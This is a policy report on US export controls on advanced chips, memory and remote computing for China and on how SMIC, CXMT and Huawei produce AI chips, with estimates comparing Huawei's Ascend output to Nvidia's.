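The October 2022 rule tried to achieve this with two numerical limits. The first was 4,800 for processing power, which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then its leading chip, scored 4,992. The second limit was 600 gigabytes per second for how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips.

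A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia only had to keep its chips below one of them. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* explains how it did so. Nvidia's chips contain tiny fuses that it can blow after manufacture to switch off a defective part. It blew fuses on A100s to slow their connections without reducing their processing power, and sold them to China as the A800. It also made a version of the newer H100 with slower connections, called the H800. US officials had assumed that a new chip for China would take years to develop.

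Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but BIS did not fix it until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China in the intervening year, though some of that was for chips with little use in AI. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on H800s, which BIS had banned more than a year before the model's release. For companies that bought enough of these chips, the controls are unlikely to have caused much delay before late 2023.

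The October 2023 rule removed the limit on connections and added one on processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had much less processing power than the H100 but faster memory. Nvidia could legally sell it in China throughout 2024.

The second Trump administration changed its mind about the H20 twice in 2025. In April it told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant licences, and it began issuing them in August after Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. His policy could succeed only if China bought a good deal of advanced computing power from Nvidia, whereas Sullivan had wanted China to have as little as possible.

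In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS now reviews chips case by case if their processing power is rated below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 limit, and their memory speed is under a set limit. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders. For each product, it can send China at most half as many units as it has shipped to customers for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from the shipments.

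BIS wrote that these conditions were meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Taken literally, this is a far weaker aim than Sullivan's, because a very small American lead would satisfy it. BIS also referred to maintaining technological superiority in the same document.

According to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the volume cap could allow up to a million chips. These would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026. But Nvidia stopped making H200s for China around the beginning of March while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. It said later that month that it would restart, but by December, Faisal reports, it had stopped selling the licensed chips. China therefore lacks H200s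 partly because Beijing itself resisted Nvidia imports, and an estimate of what American denial achieved should exclude that part of the shortfall.

Some chips also reach China illegally. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into the country, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

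### High-bandwidth memory

Until December 2024, Chinese companies could legally buy high-bandwidth memory from the American company Micron as well as from SK Hynix and Samsung. The October 2022 rule restricted machines for making ordinary memory in China but not imports of finished high-bandwidth memory.

BIS announced the memory controls on 2 December 2024, in the same rule that covered the additional machines, and gave suppliers until 31 December to comply. The foreign direct product rule extended the controls to Korean memory. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the whole package would "impair the PRC's ability to indigenize the production of advanced technologies". This aim differed from that of the limits on Nvidia's chips, because the memory was for processors that China designed itself.

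Chinese companies had plenty of warning, because news organizations reported during the summer of 2024 that Washington was preparing the rule. Buyers stockpiled memory that Huawei later used in its Ascend chips. The rule also did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so each H20 that Nvidia sold to China after December 2024 still included 96 gigabytes of it, and each H200 would include 141 gigabytes.

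### Remote computing

A Chinese company can use an Nvidia chip without importing it, for example by renting time on one in Malaysia and sending its work over the internet. BIS closed part of this route in November 2023 by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, but a Chinese company could still rent chips owned by others.

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to restrict exports of advanced chips worldwide with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and exporters were then unsure whether the older license requirement for Chinese-owned companies still applied. BIS did not confirm that it did until 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License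 Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

The rule on renting took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026) gives its official purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The threshold is a combined processing power of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. To stop operators from dividing a large customer's work among several small sites, BIS counts data centres together if they share work over a network.

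BIS also now requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it fears that buyers there will pass them on to China. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. It is unclear how many of them were breaking the law before the rule. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals significant but contestable. The rule could still change, because BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January.

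### The annual defence bill

BIS made almost all of these rules under authority that Congress had already given it, so it can relax them without a vote in Congress. Three bills would limit that freedom. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that supporters were already trying to add them to the annual defence bill in July 2026, when Beijing condemned them as a threat to global supply chains. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills' backers needed from congressional leaders. Faisal describes what the bills contain.

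- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and would restrict remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track the location of advanced AI chips or monitor inventories of them.
- The MATCH Act would restrict ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to China after giving allied governments 150 days to match American controls. The companies would need US permission to service restricted machines that are already there.

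As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill or published its final text. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%.

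### Gaps that left time to stockpile

China had months or years to buy most of these items after the United States made clear that it wanted to restrict China's chip industry. Some gaps came from grace periods and slow negotiations with allies, and others from limits that Nvidia could design around. The H20 reversals had a similar effect, because buyers who have lost access once have good reason to buy extra when sales resume.

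| What China could still get | Main gap |
|---|---|
| TSMC's chips for Huawei | May 2019 to September 2020 |
| Most American machines for SMIC | December 2020 to October 2022 |
| ASML's advanced DUV machines | October 2022 to the end of 2023 |
| Nvidia's A800 and H800 | November 2022 to October 2023 |
| High-bandwidth memory in separate stacks | October 2022 to December 2024 |
| Nvidia's H20 | Early 2024 to April 2025, and again from August 2025 |
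| Large-scale rental of advanced chips abroad | October 2022 to November 2026, or February 2027 for existing services |

How much China gains by buying before a rule takes effect depends on how long the purchase lasts. A Chinese company cannot store rented computing time, so it loses that supply soon after the rule takes effect. Huawei can stockpile memory stacks, but it can use each one in only one processor. An AI chip works for several years, though newer chips overtake it in that time. A DUV machine can keep printing chips for a decade or more, so the fifteen months in which ASML could sell its best ones freely may matter for longer than the year of A800 sales. But these machines need spare parts and regular maintenance, so the servicing provisions of the MATCH Act could still reduce the value of those China has already bought.

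## How China makes advanced chips and memory without the denied machines

SMIC now makes chips slightly denser than TSMC's 6-nanometre ones, although it has none of the EUV machines that TSMC uses. It uses older DUV machines with extra manufacturing steps, which cost money and spoil more of the silicon. Chinese companies have had more trouble with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and its scarcity is probably what limits Huawei's output of AI chips in 2026.

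### Printing fine lines with older machines

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon that it later cuts into dies. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the material below. In one exposure, a DUV machine can print lines about 80 nanometres apart. SMIC's newest process needs some lines about 32 nanometres apart, so the factory multiplies the lines after printing them:

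1. It prints a row of temporary ridges.
2. It covers the sides of every ridge with a thin film.
3. It removes the ridges and leaves the film standing. Each ridge had two sides, so there are now twice as many lines, half as far apart.
4. It treats these lines as new ridges and repeats the process, which halves the distance again.

Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's leading phone of late 2025, to reconstruct these steps in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* They infer that SMIC printed ridges 128 nanometres apart to form transistor parts 32 nanometres apart. The chip's finest wires also seem to have gone through both rounds of doubling, whereas the wires in a TSMC 6-nanometre chip they opened for comparison needed only one.

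Each round of doubling requires more coating and etching. It also produces only long parallel lines, so the factory has to expose the layer again to cut them wherever the circuit needs a gap. This work occupies machines that could be processing other wafers, and each additional mask costs money. Each new exposure must line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres, and every added step is another chance for dust or misalignment to ruin a die. If each added step ruined one die in a thousand, a hundred added steps would ruin nearly 10% of the dies.

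### SMIC's processes compared with TSMC's

SMIC was shipping 7-nanometre chips by 2022. It has since improved the process twice, and the Kirin 9030 uses the version called N+3. Process names are a poor guide to what a factory can make, so the figures below give the number of transistors per square millimetre. The N+4 and N+5 figures are Ahmad and Wagner's estimates of what SMIC could reach without EUV, and the N3P figure comes from Epoch AI.

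| Process | Status | Transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | Several generations old | 108 million |
| SMIC N+3 | In Huawei phones since late 2025 | 113 million |
| SMIC N+4 | Possible by 2028 | 138 million |
| SMIC N+5 | Hypothetical | 164 million |
| TSMC N3P | Used for Nvidia's Rubin chips | 224 million |

TSMC's leading process fits about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC's, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until 2030. SMIC has moved only slightly past the 7-nanometre limit that Khan and Flynn predicted. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found SMIC's N+3 process significantly less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung.

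Huawei has fallen further behind than SMIC's progress suggests. Huawei was one of the first customers for TSMC's 5-nanometre process before the United States cut off its access to TSMC in 2020. If SMIC achieves N+4 as Ahmad and Wagner imagine it, Huawei will be back to the transistor density it was buying before the cutoff.

Density is also a poor guide to speed or power use. Apple's low-power processor core does 20% more integer arithmetic than the fastest core in the Kirin 9030 while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Ahmad and Wagner attribute part of the difference to Huawei's designs rather than SMIC's machines.

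Further progress will be harder. To reach N+4, SMIC would probably have to apply the second round of doubling to more layers. For N+5, it would have to move the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which requires new steps to thin and align the wafer. Ahmad and Wagner think each change is feasible on its own, but that together they will take longer and leave less room for error than the move to N+3.

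### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

Yield falls as dies get bigger, because one defect can ruin a whole die. If defects land at random, the expected yield is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit area. Multiplying them gives the average number of defects on a die, and the formula gives the chance that a die has none.

The Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. Its successor, the 950, has two of about 400 mm² each. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the yield is about 26% for the larger die and 45% for the smaller one. The table also includes a phone chip the size of the Kirin 9030 and two other defect rates.

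| Defects per cm² | Phone chip, 140 mm² | 950 die, 400 mm² | 910C die, 665 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 76% | 45% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 57% | 20% | 7% |

A standard wafer holds about 80 of the larger dies or 140 of the smaller ones. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 21 of the larger dies would work, or 63 of the smaller ones, so Huawei would get about 80% more working silicon from each wafer by choosing the smaller die. At 0.4 defects per square centimetre, it would get three times as much as with the larger die. Manufacturers can also sell some faulty dies after switching off the damaged part, so the usable share may be higher than the formula suggests.

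Huawei could use large dies in the 910C because TSMC had made many of them, in a factory that was more mature and had fewer defects than SMIC's. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, well above the two million that CSIS reported. In September 2025 they expected Huawei to use up this stock within nine months. The 950 relies much more on SMIC, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for its smaller dies. As a result, each 950 has 40% less logic silicon than a 910C. Huawei can make up some of the difference by joining more dies in one package, which TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* also considers a way for Chinese designers to get reasonable yields.

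SMIC's defect rate is not public, and the reported yields vary widely. According to a 2025 press report reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki, its 5-nanometre process was expected to have a yield of around 30% and to cost customers 50% more than TSMC's. Another rumour put the yield at 60% to 70%, but Wccftech reported that a rival tipster thought it was made up. Neither figure means much without a die size, because a factory with a 76% yield on phone chips could have a 26% yield on the 910C's larger dies.

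### How many wafers SMIC can make

Estimates of China's advanced capacity also disagree. Patel and colleagues gave what they called a conservative estimate for SMIC of 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that the whole country was making fewer than 20,000 such wafers a month in February 2026, less than half the 2025 estimate for SMIC alone. The estimates may differ because Patel and colleagues counted what the installed machines could process, while Nikkei's sources counted actual output.

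The official targets are much higher. Nikkei's sources gave a goal of 100,000 wafers within one to two years. UBS, in a February 2026 note quoted by Improve the News, had heard of a target of 150,000 to 160,000 a month by the end of 2027. TrendForce (2025), citing the Financial Times, described three new plants for Huawei's AI chips whose combined output could exceed what SMIC was then producing on comparable lines. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei owns and runs these plants.

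SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Chinese foundry group Hua Hong. Ahmad and Wagner say it is doing so at the government's direction rather than by choice. American controls that name SMIC will matter less if other factories can run the same processes.

Even the lowest capacity estimate would be enough to make Huawei's AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million of them in 2026. If each chip had two 400 mm² dies and SMIC's wafers had 0.4 defects per square centimetre, Huawei would need about 9,000 wafers a month, less than half of Nikkei's figure. It would need more wafers if many chips were lost during packaging.

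SMIC also has customers other than Huawei. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that a shortage of this capacity is a more immediate constraint on Chinese chip designers than their design skills. This may be true of the smaller designers, which have less influence over SMIC than Huawei does, even if Huawei is short of memory rather than wafers.

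*SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. This figure does not show how many advanced chips SMIC makes, because most of its capacity is for older chips. AnySilicon puts total capacity at the equivalent of 1.097 million 8-inch wafers a month. The 60,000 advanced wafers a month that Patel and colleagues expected would be about 12% of that total when converted to 8-inch equivalents.

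### Why memory limits output in 2026

High-bandwidth memory starts as ordinary memory dies. The manufacturer etches tiny holes through them, fills the holes with copper, grinds the dies thin and stacks them, usually eight or twelve high. A single bad layer can spoil the stack. If each layer in a stack of eight succeeds 96% of the time, 72% of the stacks work, but at 84% only 25% do.

These figures happen to resemble the gap between SK Hynix and CXMT. According to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), CXMT's yields are about 20% to 30% on HBM3E, the type that earned most of the industry's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. SK Hynix's yields are around 70%. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like HBM3, the previous generation.

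CXMT knows how to make ordinary memory, and was the world's fourth-largest supplier in the second quarter of 2026, with 10% of revenue. Patel and colleagues credit its rise to strong engineers, to recruits from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and to foreign toolmakers that taught it parts of the process. Iraq's centrifuge programme likewise benefited from hiring people who had already done the work.

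HBM has taken CXMT longer. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that the company had delayed HBM3 to the second half of 2026. In August it was making small quantities of HBM3E and planned to expand in 2027, according to The Information, as summarized by Yim for Reuters. The chip designers Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head were testing it. In late October one of Reuters' sources expected limited production to begin within two months.

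Most of CXMT's expansion will come too late for chips that Huawei sells in 2026. Epoch AI uses forecasts that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished AI chip, so it counts wafers started in the autumn of 2026 towards 2027.

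A stockpile of foreign memory has made up for much of the shortage. Patel and colleagues estimate that China bought 13 million HBM stacks before the American controls took effect. Samsung sold it 11.4 million of these directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the compliance deadline. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Huawei used much of its share in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the rest to run out in 2026.

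Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how few of Huawei's chips use Chinese HBM.

| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The smuggling figures are speculative. Patel and colleagues exposed one route, in which distributors shipped non-working chips with HBM attached, and think it has since closed. Reuters' sources say Chinese chipmakers still look for HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price.

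Patel and colleagues underestimated slower memory as a workaround. They predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026, and they thought slower memory was unsuitable for the leading language models. But Huawei designed the 950PR, which accounts for half of Epoch AI's estimate, around memory similar to phone memory. This memory moves data half as fast as the 910C's, so the chip is much better suited to reading a user's prompt than to writing the answer. Huawei has therefore been better at keeping up the number of chips it makes than at keeping them useful.

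Rising prices are further evidence of a shortage. Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers had raised their prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose. The American controls are only partly responsible, because memory is scarce everywhere. Epoch AI notes that even Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, is reducing the memory in its next flagship chip.

Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026 with enough memory for all the logic dies it could get. This assumes that SMIC would have given Huawei a large share of its capacity, and the figure for that capacity may be too high. The estimate still supports their view that memory was the tighter limit. So does China's request, during trade talks in 2025, that the United States relax its HBM controls, since China did not ask for lithography machines or more access to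 TSMC.

### Chinese machines

To expand without foreign suppliers, SMIC would need Chinese lithography machines. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines by July. Immersion machines print finer lines than other DUV machines because they have water between the lens and the wafer. SMIC needs them for its 7-nanometre work.

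James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, gives Chinese manufacturers' target as only five lithography machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. A small workshop can make thousands of copies of a simple centrifuge, as Kemp showed, but a lithography machine contains far more precise parts and has to run almost continuously for years.

EUV is at a much earlier stage. News of a Chinese prototype emerged in late 2025, but the prototype had still made no chips by August 2026, according to James. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported that in October Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography. He did not confirm a date for a usable machine.

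The same month, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype of the light source for an EUV machine. It produced 15 watts, while ASML's commercial sources produce hundreds, and a weaker source makes each exposure take longer. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that the source is three to five years from mass production, with power and long-term stability as the main problems. The company says that 90% of the source is Chinese, but the remaining 10% could include the parts that are hardest to replace.

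A complete machine also needs a mechanism that positions the wafer to within a nanometre or so, and extremely smooth mirrors, because lenses absorb EUV light. Engineers then have to get the machine to print working chips with a good yield before anyone can build it in quantity. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) is similarly cautious about the Chinese announcements, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines to help SMIC until after 2030.

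Chinese toolmakers are stronger in machines for etching, which removes material, and deposition, which adds it. Repeated patterning requires SMIC to do more of both, and it can do some of this extra work on Chinese equipment. Huawei has also set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of foreign tools, both to use in its own factories and to take apart.

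### What China still buys abroad

ASML's NXT:1980, an older immersion DUV machine, can make 7-nanometre chips. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that ASML could still sell it to China, including to some SMIC sites. Chinese companies also stockpiled other Japanese and Dutch machines before allied controls matched American ones. CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024, expecting the United States to put it on the Entity List. The United States did not, so CXMT could keep buying.

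Memory and packaging machines are less restricted than lithography, according to Epoch AI.

| Work | Main foreign suppliers | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching holes through thin dies | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Only Lam's machines |
| Filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Grinding wafers thin | DISCO, Accretech | A few limits |
| Bonding wafers or dies together | EV Group, Besi, Applied Materials | No |
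| Checking the alignment of bonded dies | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

The controls cover the newest Korean machines for stacking HBM, but Patel and colleagues think CXMT can run older ones more slowly without much extra cost. CXMT's poor yields may therefore be due more to inexperience than to missing machines. If so, yields should improve with practice, as Epoch AI assumes in its forecast.

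The unrestricted bonding machines matter for logic too, because Huawei plans to get around the limits of DUV by stacking one layer of logic on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Huawei reports that its first partly stacked phone chip, in 2026, fits 54% more transistors into the same footprint. Both layers have to work, so if Huawei stacked untested pairs of the 400 mm² dies with a 45% yield, only about 20% of the pairs would be good. Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030.

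Besi, a leading Dutch maker of bonding machines, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. The Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced a rival machine in March 2026. This gives Chinese buyers the prospect of a domestic alternative, but their recent orders suggest they still want the foreign machine while they can get it.

Design software is a partial exception to China's dependence on foreign tools. Huawei cannot buy from the leading American suppliers, Synopsys and Cadence, and has designed several generations of phone chips with Chinese tools instead. The Chinese tools do not yet replace everything the American companies sell.

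Chinese factories also depend on foreign suppliers for machines they already own and for some that are made in China. Companies such as VAT Group of Switzerland make specialized vacuum components for chipmaking equipment, and Patel and colleagues noted that Swiss rules did not stop them from selling to China. Chinese toolmakers can use these components in nominally domestic machines, but an embargo on the components would interrupt the supply of those machines. SMIC can stockpile common spare parts for its lithography machines, but without foreign servicing the machines would gradually lose accuracy and run for fewer hours, and China cannot yet replace them in quantity.

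## How Huawei's Ascend chips compare with Nvidia's in power and number

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, and that the average Huawei chip will have less than a sixth of the computing power of the average Nvidia chip. Huawei's total output of computing power would therefore be just under 4% of Nvidia's. To make up for its weaker chips, Huawei links hundreds or thousands of them into one machine. Chinese companies now run many of their AI models on Ascends and have begun to train some on them, which is harder.

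### Single chips

An AI chip's speed depends mainly on how fast it does arithmetic and how fast its memory supplies data. The table rates arithmetic with the processing-power formula from the US export rules. The H100 and H200 figures are Nvidia's specifications, and the others come from Epoch AI or are derived from its estimates.

| Chip | First shipped | Arithmetic rating | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
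|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,500 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 15,800 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 8.0 |

The 950 has half the H100's arithmetic rating and less than a sixth of the B300's. The B300 figure is for 4-bit numbers, which are precise enough for running many models but less common in training. Huawei does better on memory speed. The 950DT's memory is a little faster than the H100's, somewhat slower than the H200's and half as fast as the B300's.

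Ratings also overstate how well a chip performs in practice. The 910C has 79% of the H100's rating, but researchers at DeepSeek found that it performed only 60% as well. McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, reports this finding in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory speed per dollar. Chinese companies cannot legally buy a B300, so the comparison matters mostly outside China, in markets that Huawei is exploring, such as Malaysia and Egypt.

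### Why the 950 has a lower rating than the 910C

Huawei's 2026 chip has 36% less rated computing power than its 2025 chip, mainly because Huawei chose smaller dies to improve SMIC's yield.

SMIC's newer process should have let Huawei fit more arithmetic circuits into each square millimetre, but Huawei used some of the space to make the chip easier to program. Earlier Ascend chips worked in a way incompatible with software written for Nvidia chips, and the 950 adds hardware for Nvidia's method.

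The 950 is also less of a step backwards than its rating suggests. It can do about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or twice as many 4-bit ones. The 910C has no hardware for 8-bit floating-point numbers, which many AI models use, so it processes them as 16-bit numbers, at about 780 trillion operations per second. A developer whose model works well with 8-bit numbers can therefore do more calculations per second on the 950, if its memory can supply data fast enough.

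McGuire suggests another explanation for the lower rating. SMIC may have made few or none of the earlier Ascend dies. If so, Huawei made a weaker chip because it had lost its supply from TSMC and had to design something that SMIC could produce. This is compatible with Epoch AI's explanation, because poor yields at SMIC would also force Huawei to design a weaker chip.

### How many Ascends used TSMC's dies

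TSMC made enough dies for every Ascend chip that Huawei was estimated to ship in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues put shipments at 507,000 in 2024, mostly the 910B, which has one die. For 2025 they expected 805,000, including 653,000 of the two-die 910C. Those chips would need about two million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth failed during packaging. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million from TSMC, many of them through the company Sophgo.

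SMIC was also making Ascend dies by then, so TSMC's actual share was probably below 100%. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a 2025 interview, McGuire said outsiders did not know how many SMIC had made. Patel and colleagues think production in both years would have been much lower without the TSMC dies. Huawei's output before 2026 is therefore poor evidence of what China could make by itself.

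### Counting Huawei's output in H100-equivalents

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power equal to the rated performance of one H100. An Ascend 950 counts as 0.51 H100-equivalents and a 910C as 0.79. On this basis, Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is as follows.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
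| 910C | Foreign HBM from 2024 and 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's share of Nvidia's output is

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 = 3.8%

At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share is at most 6%. The Wall Street Journal has also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This is not fully independent confirmation of Epoch AI's total, because half of that total is also a shipping plan that the press attributed to Huawei. If Huawei misses its plans, both figures will be too high.

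Huawei's output is between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's when measured by total memory speed instead of arithmetic. Its computing power falls to about 0.5% of Nvidia's if only the 950DTs with Chinese HBM are counted. This last figure is the closest to what China could sustain in chips with fast memory if it ran out of foreign parts, but it leaves out the 950PR, which may be almost entirely Chinese.

Epoch AI forecasts that Chinese HBM alone would support about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM should shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold as Chinese memory makers expand, but Nvidia will get about nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from 2.7 times in 2026. Even if Huawei could smuggle in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied that year, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

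### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four.

| Source | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | None given |
| McGuire, median scenario | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high scenario | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone, over 5 million with unlimited HBM |
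| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei can make in 2026 differ mainly because of memory. Patel and colleagues expected Chinese-made HBM to be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and Epoch AI's figure for the same supply is close, at 240,000. Epoch AI's total is five times as high because it also counts stockpiled and smuggled HBM and the slower memory used in the 950PR.

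People also confuse dies with finished chips. Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. A die is useless without memory, so this figure is a poor guide to how many chips Huawei can sell, but it does show how quickly output could rise if China solved its memory problem.

Some of the gap for 2025 may come from different definitions of Chinese production. The Commerce Department's figure was for chips that China would make, and officials may have left out those with dies from TSMC. McGuire thought the government probably had good reasons for its low number. But his high scenario, which he meant as an aggressive assumption, matches two research groups' current estimates for that year.

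These disagreements matter less for the comparison with Nvidia. In McGuire's high scenario, Huawei produces about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In his median scenario, the figures are under 3% and then 1%. His high scenario has a third more Ascend chips than Epoch AI's estimate but gives a similar percentage for 2026, partly because he expected Nvidia to make 6.75 million chips.

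### Linking weaker chips

The largest AI models do not fit on one chip, so developers split them across many chips that must constantly exchange data. Nvidia links 72 chips in a single rack, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks. A CloudMatrix has about a quarter more computing power than a rack of 72 B300s, by the export-rule rating, and twice the total memory bandwidth. But it needs more than five times as many chips, which take up more space, use more electricity and fail more often.

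Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, said in September 2026 that the company had shipped more than 1,000 of these systems to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) identifies them as 910C systems. If each had 384 chips, they would contain at least 384,000 910Cs in total, which is plausible given how many Huawei has made.

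The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is supposed to link up to 8,192 chips. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, any chip can send data to any other at full speed, even when all of them are busy. Epoch AI explains that Huawei cannot do this with thousands of chips, so it groups them, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Neighbouring chips have fast direct connections, but data for a distant chip has to pass through shared links that can become congested.

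The arrangement better suits models made up of many "experts", only a few of which process any given piece of text. Many recent models are built this way. A developer can spread the experts over a large system so that each chip holds only a few and the weak chips share the work. The benefit depends on software that keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge the whole system's performance.

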